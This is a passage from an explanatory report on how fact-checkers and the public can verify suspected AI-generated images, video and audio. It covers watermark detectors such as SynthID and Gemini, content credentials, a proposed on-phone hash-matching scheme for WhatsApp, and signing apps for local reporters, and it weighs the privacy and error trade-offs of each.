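This case is the strongest counterexample to the claim that faster is better. A provenance checker could correctly report within seconds that the video has no credential or watermark, and officials could cite that as a sign of forgery.

Without independent footage, such as the videos journalists collected of the Ghanaian campaign speech, reporters may be unable to conclude more than "no sign of AI". In one case Wojciak and anlen describe, low resolution alone prevented detectors from reaching a conclusion about a clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky.

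Ordinary viewers also dismiss real footage. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop that many people online dismissed as a deepfake despite evidence that it was authentic. A correct verdict may therefore leave many of the trader's viewers unconvinced.

#### The flood clip

Provenance does best here, but only on the public post. A label from Instagram or LinkedIn doesn't stay on a copy that someone saves and sends on WhatsApp, so the 50,000 people who receive the clip privately see no warning. The figures for people reached are averages over many such clips, some labelled by the platform and some not. About 25,000 people would notice the label on a clip that has one.

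A tipline could answer much sooner if its staff looked for the generator's watermark before starting a full investigation. If the check took an hour, the first person to ask would have an answer seven hours after the clip appeared, instead of more than three days.

### Watermark checks by fact-checkers and the public

Fact-checkers already work this way. After American immigration officers detained Ghana's former finance minister, Ken Ofori-Atta, in January 2026, GhanaFact, which takes claims from the public, used Google's SynthID detector to check circulating pictures that supposedly showed his arrest. The detector reported with very high confidence that Google's AI had made them. *Combatting AI with AI* (Danso and Shaban, 2026) also describes a campaign video from an opposition party in Cameroon. The detector found the SynthID watermark in three parts that made up about half of the video.

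Members of the public can run similar checks. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced that anyone could upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google later added video, including the soundtrack, and Gemini can identify which seconds contain the watermark. OpenAI released its own checker in 2026, according to EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification newsletter. Someone who doubts a clip may therefore get an answer in a minute without using a tipline.

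The main objection is that these tools cover only some generators, and users may misread a negative result. Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* in July that Gemini recognised only Google's own content, although OpenAI had also started using SynthID. OpenAI's checker covered still images and sound but not video. If the flood clip came from an OpenAI product, neither tool could find a watermark in its pictures, and the tipline could again take three days to answer instead of seven hours.

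Gemini also mixes the watermark check with its own judgement. When GhanaFact asked it about a picture of the Nigerian footballer Victor Osimhen proposing to an actress on the pitch, Gemini called the picture AI-made because of distorted hands and garbled text on the stadium displays. It was probably right, but it was judging by visible flaws, which better image generators will avoid. A fact-checker should record whether an answer came from the watermark check or from Gemini's judgement.

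Even Gemini's watermark check has failed. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking website Lead Stories, uploaded a real picture and an AI picture to the same chat, in both orders, and did the same with videos. Each time, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, so it labelled a real photograph AI-made when the fake came first and missed the fake's watermark when the real one came first. Google fixed the fault on 16 July 2026, and Schenk's tests suggested the fix worked. Before then, a fact-checker who went through a day's submissions in one chat could have published several wrong verdicts.

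Privacy matters less for a viral clip than for a private recording. A tipline that uploads somebody's family video to Gemini gives Google a copy, and the sender may have agreed to share it only with the fact-checkers.

Credentials are less useful to a tipline than watermarks because WhatsApp's compression breaks the credentials' hard binding. Staff can ask people to send the original as a document, but most people who forward a rumour never had it. No tipline appears to have published how often it finds a readable credential.

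### Matching known fakes on the phone

Reis and colleagues propose a way to warn people inside encrypted chats about images and videos that fact-checkers have already debunked:

1. WhatsApp keeps a list of hashes of debunked items and sends it to every phone.
2. When someone tries to send a picture, the app computes its perceptual hash, the kind of fingerprint that tiplines use to match images, and compares it with the list.
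3. If the hash matches, the app shows a warning or refuses to send the picture.
4. Otherwise it encrypts and sends the picture as usual.
5. The recipient's app decrypts the picture and compares it with its own list. If there is a match, the app shows a warning, with details of the fact-check, and can prevent further forwarding.

WhatsApp's servers never have access to the picture's contents. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that tiplines could supply the list, because people tend to send in popular images early. Reports from a few people who doubt an image could then protect many others who don't, which ordinary tiplines struggle to do.

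Reis and colleagues estimated the scheme's potential from past messages but did not build it, and WhatsApp opposes any such scanning on people's phones. Their 40.7% for Brazil is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because some people would ignore a warning and others would alter the picture until it no longer matched.

The main objection is that the app would check private messages against a list that somebody else controls. A government could press WhatsApp to add a protest poster or an embarrassing photograph, and the same software would search for it. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that adding components to the app creates more opportunities for security breaches. They also suggest that Facebook could optionally collect statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send debunked images. That would considerably weaken the case that the system protects privacy, because a report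 that someone sent a listed picture reveals what was in the message.

Wrongly blocked pictures are another problem. Reis and colleagues cite 2017 figures of 4.5 billion images a day on WhatsApp. If the software wrongly matched one image in a million, it would flag 4,500 pictures by mistake every day. The team suggests saving space on the phone with a Bloom filter, a way of storing a list that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there. An ordinary Bloom filter also recognises only exact hashes. A cropped picture usually has a slightly different hash, so the app would need a longer list or another method to catch altered copies.

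Even a perfect match could be misleading, because the hash identifies a photograph and not its caption. If a fact-checker debunks a flood picture because its caption names the wrong city, the app might also stop people from sending it with the correct location or sending it to relatives to warn them about it. In these cases, a warning with a link to the fact-check would do less harm than a block. Reis and colleagues leave the choice between the two to WhatsApp.

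The proposal would not help with the Telugu voice note because it covers only images and videos. An audio version might catch later copies of the note, but not a new script in the same cloned voice.

### Signing tools for local reporters

Signing tools could help with the trader's video, where provenance otherwise fails. If a local reporter had filmed the same scene on a phone that signs its recordings, she could have shown within seconds that a particular device had recorded it at a particular time. Such phones are on sale, but many local reporters can't afford them. ProofMode, a free app from the privacy software developer Guardian Project, adds signed records on ordinary phones. No published trial appears to have tested whether such records persuade the public when officials call a recording fake.

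The main objection is that the police could use the same record to find the person filming. She can leave out the location, but that weakens the recording as proof of where the event happened. WITNESS held a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 on how to protect both reliable information and privacy, and published a report on the surveillance risks of content authenticity tools.

Most witnesses will never have such a tool. WITNESS expects that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance, so it also trains people to verify recordings without it. In 2024 it held a workshop on community-based verification for 17 local journalists from West and Central Africa, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah. Skills like these would help with any eyewitness video, including the trader's, whatever phone she had.

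A network with little money may have to choose. Mohamed recommends that Sudan start with tiplines, more fact-checking and public education, and add specialised AI tools as its institutions become able to support them. This fits the Sudanese cases from 2023 and 2024, when most of the false material was text or real footage taken out of context. The argument for delaying the AI tools weakens as AI-made recordings become more common.

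A radio station could also combine signing with community checking. If it received the trader's video over WhatsApp, it could sign and time-stamp its copy immediately. This would prove that this exact file existed before the officials' denial and that nobody had altered the station's copy since. It wouldn't prove that the scene was real, because a station can sign a fake as easily as a genuine video. If the trader could hand over the original file from her phone, the station's copy would also keep details that WhatsApp's compression removes and a forensic specialist may need.
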